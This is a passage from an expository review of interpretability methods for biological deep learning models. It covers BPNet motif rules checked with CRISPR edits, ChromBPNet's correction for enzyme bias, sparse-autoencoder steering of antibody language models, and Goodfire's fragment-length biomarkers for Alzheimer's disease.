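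The team looked for the Nanog rhythm in the genome and found that distances between Nanog motifs cluster around multiples of 10.5 letters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team used BPNet's scores to help decide which places counted as Nanog motifs. If the network gives well-spaced motifs higher scores, the map will contain more of them. The measured binding is better evidence, since Nanog's signal was on average higher where the motifs had the preferred spacing. Traditional motif-finding methods did not detect the rhythm, and neither did a version of BPNet with only one convolutional layer. Avsec and colleagues think a model has to take in a long stretch of DNA to learn it.

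### Editing the cells

To test the model experimentally, the team used CRISPR, a method for editing DNA at a chosen place in living cells. They picked one region on chromosome 10 that had a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding. In some cells they changed two letters of the Sox2 motif, and in others two letters of the Nanog motif. They grew three separate cell lines for each edit and measured binding again.

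| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results. The most informative is that Sox2 binding did not change after the Nanog edit, because it confirms that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but not the reverse.

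If Nanog binding had survived the Sox2 edit, the rule would still have described BPNet faithfully, but BPNet would have been wrong about the cells. The colon cancer team, by contrast, showed that tumour cells beside fat predict death but never established that their risk model relies on this feature. Avsec and colleagues tested both whether the rule described BPNet and whether it held in cells. They could also run BPNet on the exact sequence they had created in the cells, so a mismatch would have been easy to trace.

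The researchers edited only one region, which they chose because it showed the patterns they wanted to test. Three cell lines per edit make the result reliable for that region but not for the rest of the genome. The edits also destroyed motifs instead of moving them, so they did not directly test the 10.5-letter spacing. A direct test would insert five letters between two motifs, which turns one to the opposite side of the helix, and then insert ten or eleven. Nanog binding should fall with the first insertion and largely recover with the second.

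### Why the aims met here

Biologists already thought in terms of motifs before BPNet. TF-MoDISco gave them a short list of motifs, and they can understand a rule such as "a Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind nearby" without knowing about neural networks. P-NET's pathway labels are also familiar to biologists, but its designers assigned them in advance, whereas the BPNet team found patterns in the trained network and then compared them with known motifs.

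The inputs were also easy to change. Researchers can build almost any short DNA sequence and put it into a cell, so they can make the same change to the model's input and to the DNA it represents. This is harder with medical models, because altered records may describe patients who do not exist, and nobody can change a patient's bone density to test an X-ray model. Researchers could also repeat the measurement that the DNA model predicted after each change, whereas the pneumonia models predicted deaths, which depended partly on how doctors had treated the patients.

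The evidence for understandability is less direct. Members of the team that built BPNet used the rules to design the edits, and they did not test whether other biologists could use the rules correctly. But other groups have since adopted the output. *JASPAR 2026* reports that a public database of motifs added 353 patterns for 240 human transcription factors, found by training BPNet models and applying DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. The database's curators also checked the patterns against binding experiments done outside cells. Adoption shows that biologists find the format useful, though a list of motifs leaves out the spacing rules.

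### What the scores can miss

DeepLIFT's scores depend on the reference input. A model might add 3 points for an A at some position and 1 point for any other letter. A C there contributes 1 point compared with a reference that has no letter at that position, but −0.5 compared with an average of the four letters, which adds 1.5 points. Both scores are correct, but a biologist might conclude from the first that the C helps binding and from the second that it hinders it.

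For BPNet, Avsec and colleagues used a reference with no letters, which cannot be a real DNA sequence. They chose it because its scores agreed best with how the model's predictions changed when letters were changed one at a time. This is a sensible check of faithfulness, but changing one letter at a time understates the importance of redundant letters. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje obtained sensible results on DNA using average letter frequencies or shuffled sequences as the reference, and suggested comparing several references in some cases.

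Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction. If a model returns the smaller of two inputs, 3 and 2, one version of DeepLIFT gives all the credit to the 2, while another splits it equally between the two inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje tested such differences on artificial DNA into which they had inserted motifs for GATA1 and another factor, TAL1. When the network had to detect sequences that contained both motifs, three methods, including the first of these versions of DeepLIFT, sometimes missed the TAL1 motif. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the sanity checks for heat maps, credited the TAL1 motif in a task that depended only on GATA1.

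Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, report that no attribution method is the most faithful in every case. They recommend comparing several, and warn that papers often show only the examples in which the scores match known biology. Comparing methods helps find doubtful scores, but methods with the same weakness can agree and still be wrong. The experiments on artificial DNA measure the model's response directly, so they are better evidence for BPNet's rules than the letter scores are.

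A single score per letter can also hide a motif whose effects cancel out. If a motif lowers the signal by 2 points in the middle and raises it by 1 point on each side, its total effect is zero. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PISA, a method that separately scores every pair of input letter and output position. In a model of fruit fly DNA, PISA showed that repeats of the letters CA create a dip in the signal about 50 letters wide, with a rise on each side, although their total score at the site was close to zero. When the researchers replaced 712 of these repeats in the model's input, the dip flattened and the total hardly changed.

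McAnany and colleagues, several of whom had worked on BPNet, also retrained a model on the original stem cell data. The combined Oct4-Sox2 motif affected Oct4 binding over about 150 letters, while Nanog motifs acted only locally, which agrees with the earlier rules. But a map with a score for every pair is harder to read than a list of motifs. A region of 1,000 letters has a million scores, and even the researchers found one of their simplified plots hard to interpret because many lines overlapped.

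Rare patterns can disappear during grouping. TF-MoDISco first sorts stretches of DNA by which predictions they raise or lower, and by default it can discard a category with fewer than 100 members. Memory limits also restricted the BPNet team to grouping 50,000 stretches per factor. They still found some fairly rare motifs, such as one that binds two copies of Oct4. BPNet cannot detect effects from DNA outside its window, and the tests with artificial DNA covered only the first 160 letters.

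### ChromBPNet and the cutting enzyme

In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to measurements of how open the DNA is, which reflect the combined effects of many transcription factors. They began with an enlarged BPNet, which was highly accurate. But when they used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to explain the profile shapes it predicted, many of the patterns matched no known transcription factor. These patterns resembled the sequences that Tn5, the enzyme used in the experiment, tends to cut.

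The network had learned a property of the laboratory method, much as the COVID-19 models had learned the lettering on X-rays. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the same enzyme, Tn5, had produced the test data. Specialists could see it in the explanation because they knew what motifs look like and which sequences Tn5 prefers.

To correct the model, the team trained a small network on closed regions of DNA, where the enzyme's preferences account for much of the signal. They froze this network, trained a larger one to predict the signal the small one left unexplained, and then used only the larger one. The Tn5 patterns disappeared from the explanations. The team also compared models trained on data from two enzymes. The average distance between the two enzymes' profiles (0 means identical) was 0.81 in the raw measurements, 0.58 in the uncorrected predictions and 0.26 after correction.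 This is good evidence that the correction removed the enzymes' effects and kept the biology common to both datasets.

The corrected models yielded 41 to 60 motifs for each of five human cell lines, still few enough for a specialist to go through. Pampari and colleagues also repeated the artificial DNA test with motifs for the factors FOS and TEAD. At the right spacing and orientation, the pair had a larger effect than the sum of the two motifs' separate effects, and changing either the spacing or the orientation removed the extra effect. A BPNet model trained on measurements of FOS binding showed the same pattern. This makes the rule less likely to be a quirk of one model, but both tests were run on models, and only an experiment in cells could test this rule the way the CRISPR edits tested the one for Sox2 and Nanog.

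The method is now widely used. ENCODE, a large project that maps the working parts of the genome, has released ChromBPNet models for 1,512 datasets. The motifs that researchers find still depend on the model they interpret. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* (2026) compared a coarser model with one that predicts the signal at each DNA letter, and found 23 groups of motifs that were significantly more common in the finer model's explanations. The comparison used 1,082 sequences on which the finer model had made better predictions, so it probably overstates the difference for DNA in general.

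### AlphaGenome and distant effects

Given a million letters of human DNA, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement, including gene activity. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, report that the model matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting a genetic variant's effects. For variants that affect how open DNA is, it was on average 8 percent better than ChromBPNet at predicting whether they increase or reduce openness.

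Researchers interpret the model by changing each letter in a stretch of DNA to each of the other three and recording how the prediction changes. This needs no reference and tests the model directly. But it changes only one letter at a time, so it can miss redundant motifs, just as deletion missed redundant symptoms. It is also slow for long stretches. A million letters require three million predictions, or about 35 days at one second each, so researchers usually apply the method to a short stretch around a variant.

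One example is a small insertion found in leukaemia patients that increases the activity of TAL1, a gene 7,500 letters away. AlphaGenome predicted the increase, and the letter-by-letter changes showed that the insertion creates a motif for the factor MYB. An earlier study had already established this mechanism, so the example shows that the method can recover a known answer. This is weaker evidence than BPNet's correct predictions for edits that nobody had yet made.

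AlphaGenome's window is long enough to cover most distant effects. Of 471 confirmed pairs of a gene and an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that raises the gene's activity, 465 lie within a million letters of each other. But AlphaGenome's predictions get worse with distance, and Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimates the effect of very distant enhancers. If changing the letters of such an enhancer barely alters the prediction, that result is faithful to the model, but a biologist can't conclude from it that the enhancer has little effect in the cell. Testing that would require switching the enhancer off in living cells and measuring the gene's activity.

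## Antibody models: readable features that did not steer, and steering features that were hard to read

The BPNet team tested its rules by changing the DNA letters fed into a model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) instead changed the numbers inside antibody-generating models while they ran. They found that the learned features that were easiest to read did not control which antibodies the models generated, while the features that gave this control were hard to read.

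A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. Protein language models learn patterns from large collections of these strings. ESM-2, a widely used one, learned by filling in hidden letters. Haque and colleagues mainly studied p-IgGen, a small model with 17 million parameters that writes antibody sequences from left to right, one letter at a time.

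Antibodies are immune proteins that attach to a particular target, such as part of a virus. The binding part has a heavy chain and a light chain, each with three short regions that largely determine what the antibody recognises. The body assembles this part of the heavy chain from V, D and J gene segments. People have six heavy-chain J genes, IGHJ1 to IGHJ6, and use IGHJ4 most often. The J segment comes at the end, so a model that generates sequences from left to right produces it last. If researchers could find a feature that makes p-IgGen use a particular gene, drug developers could use it to shape the libraries of antibodies they screen.

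### The sparse autoencoder

For every letter, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers have used it on models of text, proteins and, in work on Alzheimer's disease, DNA from blood. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK(ReLU(Ex + b))

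x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the hidden state, E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder uses the remaining entries to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂.

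Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction, the pattern of numbers that the feature adds to the rebuilt hidden state. Haque and colleagues kept 32 features active at a time and made z 32 times as long as x. The features have no names at first, so people have to work out what each one responds to.

A made-up example shows why it can help to have more features than there are numbers in the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero, and k is 1. For the hidden state (3, 4), the encoder calculates 3, 4 and 5 and keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4). For the hidden state (3, 0), the encoder calculates 3, 0 and 1.8 and keeps only the 3. Someone who looked only at the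 first number in the hidden state would see 3 both times and could not tell the two cases apart, but a different feature is active in each.

### Do researchers need to untangle neurons?

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, as the AI company Anthropic (2023) explained. In the image model Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons, as three features share two numbers in the example above.

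In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from a preliminary audit of a text model that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7 percent or so have two related functions. The neuron for cats and cars may respond to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work.

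The 90 percent figure is imprecise, as Cammarata admits, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what someone regards as one job. Two studies from November 2026 provide better evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a text model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron was active for a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for another about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it promoted the word "John" in both cases.

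In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, since random text rarely relates to the neuron's subject. The researchers also found some neurons that do mix concepts.

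Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. But readable neurons would not be enough to make a large model easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest to process each piece of text.

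The evidence above comes from text and image models. For proteins, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tested how well the best single neuron or autoencoder feature recognised each of 110 biological annotations. In the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, neurons did better than features, with an average AUROC of 0.877 against 0.845. In the 650-million-parameter version, features did better (0.872 against 0.850). Whether autoencoders help with proteins therefore seems to depend on the model, and the differences are small.

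### Matching features to known biology

The autoencoder features in that comparison came from InterPLM, a project by Elana Simon and James Zou that trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2. InterPLM compares features with a public database in which curators have marked binding sites, structural motifs and other parts of proteins. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, describe the procedure and use it themselves. They scale each feature's activity to run from 0 to 1, choose a cutoff, and count the feature as "on" above it. They then calculate

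F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of "on" positions that have the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated positions where the feature is on. Suppose a feature is on at 40 amino acids, 30 of them inside a zinc finger, and the proteins contain 50 zinc-finger amino acids in total. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The researchers try several cutoffs and keep the best feature for each annotation.

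Migliorini and colleagues studied a model that predicts the structure of proteins bound to other molecules. When they counted recall by single amino acids, 29 percent of annotations had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5. When they counted it by whole complexes, the share rose to 53 percent. Under either rule, F1 measures only whether a feature and an annotation occur together, so a feature can score 1 even if it has no effect on the rest of the model.

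### What the standard features recognised

Haque and colleagues first checked whether their autoencoder had kept the biological information in p-IgGen's last layer. A logistic regression on the features identified which region of the antibody a letter belonged to with an accuracy of 0.99, and a regression on the raw hidden state did almost as well (0.98). Another regression on the features identified the heavy chain's J gene with an average F1 of 0.93 across the six genes. These results show that the autoencoder lost little information. Because each regression combined many features, they don't show that any one feature stands for a region or a gene.

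In Haque and colleagues' plots, the feature most closely related to the heavy chain's third binding region was active almost only there, while the best-matching single number in the hidden state was active all along the chain. Anyone who knows antibodies could easily name that feature, although Haque and colleagues did not test this with other readers. The plots do not settle the dispute over neurons, because they show the hidden state that passes between layers, whereas Cammarata and Tigges studied units inside the layers.

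An entry of z counted as a feature for a J gene only if its F1 was at least 0.2 higher than that of a rule that labels every antibody as using that gene. For IGHJ4, this rule scores 0.513 because about a third of the antibodies used that gene, so the threshold was 0.713. Only one feature in the last layer passed, with an F1 of 0.752. The best features in the three earlier layers scored between 0.930 and 0.949, but Haque and colleagues concentrated on the last layer.

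### Turning a feature up

Steering means adding a feature's direction d to the hidden state while the model is running:

new hidden state = h + αd

The number α sets the steering strength. Because steering changes an internal part of the model, it can test whether an explanation is faithful. If a feature causes p-IgGen to use IGHJ4, the share of generated antibodies that use IGHJ4 should increase with α.

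Haque and colleagues tried this with the three features in the last layer that best predicted IGHJ4, including two that had fallen short of the threshold. They generated 1,000 antibodies at each steering strength. None of the three reliably raised the share of IGHJ4. They report that features for other genes and in other layers also failed to steer predictably, but they do not show those results.

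### Why a good marker can be a poor control

The positions where the three features were most active suggest an explanation. Biologists use a standard numbering that gives matching positions in different antibodies the same number. Two of the features were most active at positions 119 and 120, where all human heavy-chain J genes have the same letters. These features could still help identify IGHJ4 because they responded to those letters when the preceding letters were typical of IGHJ4. The third feature was most active at position 117, on a letter that only IGHJ4 has there.

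By position 120, p-IgGen has already generated the letters that distinguish IGHJ4 from the other genes. A feature that becomes active there is a good indicator of which gene the model has produced, but amplifying it at that position can affect only the letters that follow. Amplifying it earlier may not help either, because the feature normally becomes active only after the model has generated an IGHJ4 segment.

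Haque and colleagues suggest feature splitting as another possible cause. When an autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, it can break a broad concept into narrower ones, as when a text model's feature for mathematics splits into algebra and geometry. Several features might then determine the J gene together. If p-IgGen wrote IGHJ4 only when three features were all active, raising just one of them would do nothing. In the heart failure example, by contrast, either finding was enough, so deleting one did nothing.

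The remedy, changing several features together, is also similar. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this in a small text model with three features related to philosophy, AI and wonder. The model's recipes and repair instructions stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed, but suppressing all three filled the recipes and tyre-changing instructions with placeholder text. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random changes of about the same size. Haque and colleagues amplified their three features one at a time, so they did not rule out that amplifying them together could raise IGHJ4.

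The failed steering therefore counts against the label "IGHJ4" only if the label means that the feature by itself makes the model choose IGHJ4. That claim is not faithful to the model, but the claim that the feature is active at the end of IGHJ4 segments can be.

### The ordered autoencoder

Haque and colleagues then trained an ordered autoencoder, which gives its features a fixed ranking. Training minimises

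Σₘ p(m) · ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the hidden state rebuilt from only the first m features, and the weight p(m) shrinks as m grows. With three features, the first contributes to all three reconstructions and the last to only one. The early features therefore have to capture broad patterns that are useful in every reconstruction, and finer details go to the later ones.

They searched the first 50 features for ones related to IGHJ4 and steered with two of them. They also trained ordered autoencoders on two other antibody models, IgLM (13 million parameters) and ProGen2-OAS (764 million), and steered each with a feature related to IGHJ6. The table shows the correlation between steering strength and the gene's share of the generated antibodies:

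| Model | Feature | Gene | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-IgGen | 12 | IGHJ4 | 0.943 |
| p-IgGen | 49 | IGHJ4 | −0.980 |
| ProGen2-OAS | One early feature | IGHJ6 | 0.986 |
| IgLM | One early feature | IGHJ6 | 0.872 |

Both p-IgGen features steered the model in the direction expected from their statistics, which is much stronger evidence than a good F1. However, a correlation shows how steadily the share changed rather than how much, and a drug developer would care more about the size of the change. A gene whose share rose from 40 to 42 percent in even steps would also have a correlation near 1.

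Antibodies generated by steering with feature 12 at one of the tested strengths still largely resembled natural ones in computer checks. A program that numbers antibody positions could process all 1,000, and ESM-2 assigned them about the same likelihood as natural antibodies. Their heavy chains differed from those in the test set by 23.8 letters on average, against 22.9 for natural antibodies. Nobody made the antibodies in a laboratory.

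However, features 12 and 49 were active at scattered positions along the chain, so the plots did not suggest a name for either. Haque and colleagues think steering may require this, because a feature that guides the choice of J gene has to be active before the model reaches the J segment. If so, the plots may have been the wrong way to read these features. Cammarata describes a similar case, a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions until someone noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool had analyzed only the preceding text. Researchers could check whether feature 12's activity early in an antibody predicts that IGHJ4 will follow. If it does, "IGHJ4 is coming" would be a short and accurate label.

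### Was the ordering responsible?

Haque and colleagues conclude that standard autoencoders are good enough for finding what a model represents, but that ordered ones are better for steering. The two autoencoders they trained on p-IgGen differed in more than the ordering:

| | Standard | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Features for each number in the hidden state | 32 | 8 |
| Antibodies used for training | 1,800,545 | 100,000 |
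| Active features per letter | At most 32 | 32 on average |
| Features with published IGHJ4 steering results | 3 | 2 |

The size of the feature list is the most worrying difference because, as Hinjos and Urcelay note, it affects how finely an autoencoder divides concepts. A standard autoencoder with a quarter as many features might have split the J gene less and been easier to steer. Haque and colleagues also selected the features differently, ranking the standard ones by how well they predicted the gene but looking for ordered ones among the broadest features.

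The other two models only partly resolve this doubt. In them, both kinds of autoencoder followed the same rule for active features, but Haque and colleagues report steering only with the ordered one. The replications support the claim that ordered features can steer, but do not show whether standard features would have failed. For IGHJ4, the best standard features in these models scored 0.692 and 0.679, which would have missed the threshold used for p-IgGen.

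A fair test would train both autoencoders on the same antibodies, with the same number of features and the same activation rule, and then steer with every feature that passes the threshold. Haque and colleagues call for exhaustive steering tests. An independent group should probably run them, because two team members also helped develop the ordered method.

### Steering other protein models

Work on ESM-2 supports the more general point that a feature that detects a pattern does not necessarily make the model produce it. Hinjos and Urcelay took the InterPLM features that best detected four structures and fixed each at a high value while the model rewrote short random proteins over 100 rounds. Only helices became consistently more common. The best zinc-finger feature had an F1 of 0.907, but fixing it at a high value never produced a zinc finger. A less strict score did show some movement towards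 one.

A helix depends mostly on amino acids that are close together. A zinc finger needs two pairs of particular amino acids at set distances, with about 12 others between the pairs. Pushing one feature equally at every position gives the model no information about that spacing. Steering also produced proteins with mediocre predicted folding. Hinjos and Urcelay traced this mainly to how much of each protein the procedure rewrote, so some of the failures may be due more to the procedure than to the features.

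They also found that a concept can be spread over several autoencoder features. They trained another network to imitate ESM-2's hidden states, and its single units detected annotations better than single autoencoder features did. But for most annotations, a combination of up to 20 autoencoder features did as well. This is consistent with the suggestion that Haque and colleagues' features each represented only part of the J gene.

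In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) steered ESM-2 with single neurons instead. Amplifying neurons with labels such as "high molecular weight" moved the proteins' weight, water-repelling tendency and estimated stability in the expected directions, while randomly chosen neurons had no consistent effect. But reversing either the "high weight" or the "low weight" neurons made proteins heavier. Of 100 proteins steered towards zinc fingers, one contained a correct zinc-finger pattern, and that protein probably could not fold.

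### Labels written by AI

To produce those labels, Banerjee and colleagues showed GPT-4.1-nano the proteins that most activated each neuron, with facts about each protein, and asked for several one-sentence descriptions of the neuron. Another model then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on new proteins, and the team kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activity. This method can label hundreds of thousands of neurons, but it selects for descriptions of what activates a neuron rather than what the neuron does.

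GPT-5 agents also described all 16,384 features of the sparse autoencoder for ESMC, a newer protein language model with 6 billion parameters. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used the features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier that used only the list of most active features was right 78.9 percent of the time, close to the 80.5 percent of a standard search for similar proteins. Adding the strength of the features raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6 percent.

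Hu and colleagues present the labels as the reason for each prediction. The label of the most informative feature for hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break bonds, describes a typical arrangement of their active site. This is encouraging, but the feature removes at most about 5 percent of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The classifier never uses the labels, so its accuracy, like P-NET's, is not evidence that the labels are right.

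In text models, a feature's label can differ greatly from its effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated it most. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model often replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. They also cite Arad and colleagues, who found that features that respond well to a concept in the input rarely have a strong effect on that concept in the output.

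Better labels can improve steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled a text model's features using datasets that people had already sorted by concept, instead of AI-written descriptions, and found the features much more useful for steering than an earlier study had. Poor labels are a less likely explanation for the antibody result, because Haque and colleagues also used labelled data and their standard features still failed to steer.

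Researchers can also choose units by what they add to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using both the texts that activated them and the words they promoted, and these neurons steered text models about as well as trained methods did. Researchers could do the same for p-IgGen by adding each feature's direction just before the J segment and measuring which letters become more likely. A feature that makes the letters found only in IGHJ4 more likely would be a better candidate for steering than one that activates after the model has written them.

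## Alzheimer's disease: from a large DNA model to a short list of measurements

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of disease, rather than for features that could control a model, as the antibody researchers did. Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases with AI, had built a large DNA model that detected Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, but could not tell which signal in the blood the model used. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported that the main signal was the length of DNA fragments. The two companies also built a much simpler test from eleven measurements of fragment length.

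### DNA fragments in the blood

When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the bloodstream in short pieces, called cell-free DNA. A blood sample contains millions of these fragments, from cells all over the body. Nearly all of a person's cells have the same DNA letters, but they differ in methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags called methyl groups to the letter C. Researchers can compare a fragment's tags with those of known cell types to estimate which kind of cell it came from.

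The length of a fragment depends partly on how the cell packed its DNA. The stretch wound around a nucleosome is 147 letters long, or 167 with the short linker next to it. Enzymes tend to cut between nucleosomes, so many fragments are about 167 letters long. A change in the usual mix of lengths may mean cells packed their DNA differently or died in a different way. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to look for early tumours, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

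### Pleiades and its classifier

*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prima Mente's Pleiades models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. The models learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each representing a letter or a methyl group. Pleiades summarises each DNA fragment as a list of numbers, called an embedding.

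To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a second network that uses only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. The network combines the embeddings of all the fragments in each region into one list of numbers, combines these lists into one for the patient, and calculates its prediction from that.

The training data came from an Oxford study of only 81 people, whose samples held more than 30 billion fragments before this selection. About half the participants had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell which biological mechanisms explained the predictions, according to Decoding Bio's *BioByte 127*.

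### What the classifier depends on

Goodfire first trained small models, called probes, to predict known properties of a fragment from its embedding. In the simplest kind, the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its place in the genome less accurately.

A successful probe shows that the embedding contains information about a property, but the classifier may not use that information. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for length and one for methylation, and the classifier multiplies the methylation number by zero. Probes would recover both properties perfectly, even though methylation has no effect on the prediction.

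Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and used gradients, as Grad-CAM does, to attribute the classifier's output to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Dan Balsam of Goodfire described the model as "overwhelmingly depending on fragment length" in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

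This is better evidence than the probes provide, because the attribution follows the classifier's own calculation. But a feature that correlates with length may respond to something else that varies with length, such as the number of methyl groups, since longer fragments have room for more. Gradients also describe only small changes, and can miss a signal that the classifier would start using if length were missing. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* mentions that the team removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but gives no results.

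For a more direct test, researchers could discard fragments until every person had the same mix of lengths in every region, and then run the classifier again. If the classifier relies on length, its AUROC should fall towards 0.5. All the remaining fragments would be real, so this test would avoid the problem of altered inputs that describe no actual patient.

Goodfire also plotted the embeddings in three dimensions and found that fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The researchers looked for lengths at which the curve bends unusually sharply or gently, on the theory that Pleiades represents these lengths with different precision. Some of these lengths, including 167 letters, matched known biology. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because it concerns how Pleiades stores length rather than how the classifier uses it. The article is also inconsistent about the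 bend at 167, describing it as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

### Eleven measurements

To find out whether fragment length alone could predict Alzheimer's, Goodfire chose seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than 147 letters, the length of DNA in a nucleosome core. Calculating these for 354 regions gave 2,478 candidate measurements.

The researchers then replaced each value with its rank among the same person's 354 regions, which removes differences between laboratories that affect all regions equally. Suppose three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters, so their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If another laboratory's procedure makes every fragment 5 letters longer, the averages become 165, 170 and 175, but the ranks stay the same.

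Next, a selection program picked useful measurements in each of 100 random resamples of the Oxford group. It picked eleven measurements in at least 90 of the resamples, and Goodfire combined these eleven in a logistic regression.

The result has few enough terms for a person to read, but a doctor couldn't calculate it at the bedside, as they could the seizure score, because a laboratory first has to sequence the DNA and rank hundreds of regions. The list is more useful to researchers, who had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time. They can measure the share of short fragments in a particular region without running Pleiades. Nobody has tested whether biologists outside the two companies can use the list correctly, though it consists of quantities they already know.

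Goodfire also found that some of the selected regions lie near genes with known or plausible links to Alzheimer's. This adds little evidence, because Prima Mente had chosen all 354 regions for their relevance to the disease. A better check would be to repeatedly draw eleven of the 354 at random and count how often they lie near such genes.

With 2,478 candidates and 81 people, some measurements will separate patients from controls by chance. Even if none were related to the disease, about 124 would pass the usual 5 percent significance test. Resampling does not solve this, because a measurement that separates these 81 people by chance will also separate most resamples of them. *The dangers of data double dipping* (2026) warns that Alzheimer's blood tests can look too accurate when researchers build and evaluate them on the same data. Goodfire avoided this by testing the finished model on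 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA.

### Twenty-five people

OPTIMA differed from the Oxford group mainly in the participants' ages and the method of diagnosis, and possibly in how staff had collected and sequenced the samples. For comparison, Goodfire put methylation measurements and estimates of cell type through the same selection procedure. The AUROCs in OPTIMA were:

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
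|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other two kinds of measurement. That may be true, but the interval for fragment length starts at 0.56, barely better than guessing, and overlaps the interval for methylation, which reaches 0.79. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, especially when every model is tested on the same people. Showing a real difference would require an interval for the difference itself, which Goodfire does not give in its text.

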